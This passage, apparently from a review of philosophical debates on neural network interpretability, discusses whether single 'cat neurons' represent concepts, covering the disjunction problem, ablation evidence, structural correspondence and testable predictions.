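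On this view, the cat neuron could serve as the concept "cat" when the network sorts photographs but fail when a task requires knowing what cats are like. But failure outside familiar tasks is not enough to distinguish a proxy from a concept, because people also misapply their concepts. A child who calls a fox a cat may still have the concept of a cat. Mistakes that reveal missing connections would be better evidence for Boge's view, for example if a network recognised cats but could not use that information in any task about animals.

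According to Freiesleben, Eamon Duede attributes some of the confusion to two senses of representation. Broadly, the functional sense concerns what a state does inside a system, and the relational sense concerns what it stands for outside the system. Ablation is relevant to the functional sense, and the problem of the fox concerns the relational sense.

### One neuron or many, human or not

Baker and colleagues describe several usages of "represent", and selectivity alone would be enough only on the loosest, in which any state that carries information about cats represents cats. They regard this usage as legitimate for some research. Freiesleben, Harding and Yetman each require more, including that the system use the state in some way.

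Freiesleben differs from Harding and Yetman over how much a single neuron has to do. Freiesleben tests the claim that individual neurons represent human concepts, and says he would be convinced by a network in which removing such neurons destroyed the concepts' role. Harding and Yetman define representation for internal states in general, so a pattern across a whole layer could represent cats even if no single neuron in that layer did.

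In another family of theories, a representation shares structure with what it represents, as when distances on a map mirror distances in a city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers this approach for language models. The approach suits groups of neurons better than single ones. A neuron's activation could mirror an ordering, such as animals from small to large, but a neuron that is on for cats and off otherwise has almost no structure to compare with the world.

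The category also does not have to be one that people use. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, such as textures that are typical of sweaters but that people ignore. Boge expects networks to sometimes succeed in science by detecting features for which nobody yet has a concept. A neuron labelled "cat" might therefore stand for an unnamed category that includes most cats, some foxes and a few cushions. If the network uses that category consistently, the neuron's response to one of those cushions need not be an error, though it would be if the category were cats.

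Leavitt and Morcos would want any of these claims stated so that an experiment could refute it. They rank "selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" last among their hypotheses, because nobody can say what would count against it. A prediction that selective neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without mattering. A prediction about what happens when researchers remove them is better. Because of the disjunction problem, researchers also need to predict, before the experiment, what will happen when they change the neuron's response in cases where it is supposedly mistaken. Someone who claims that a neuron stands for cats should predict that lowering its activation for a fox will improve the network's performance, while someone who claims that it stands for pointed ears should predict no improvement, unless later layers misuse the information.
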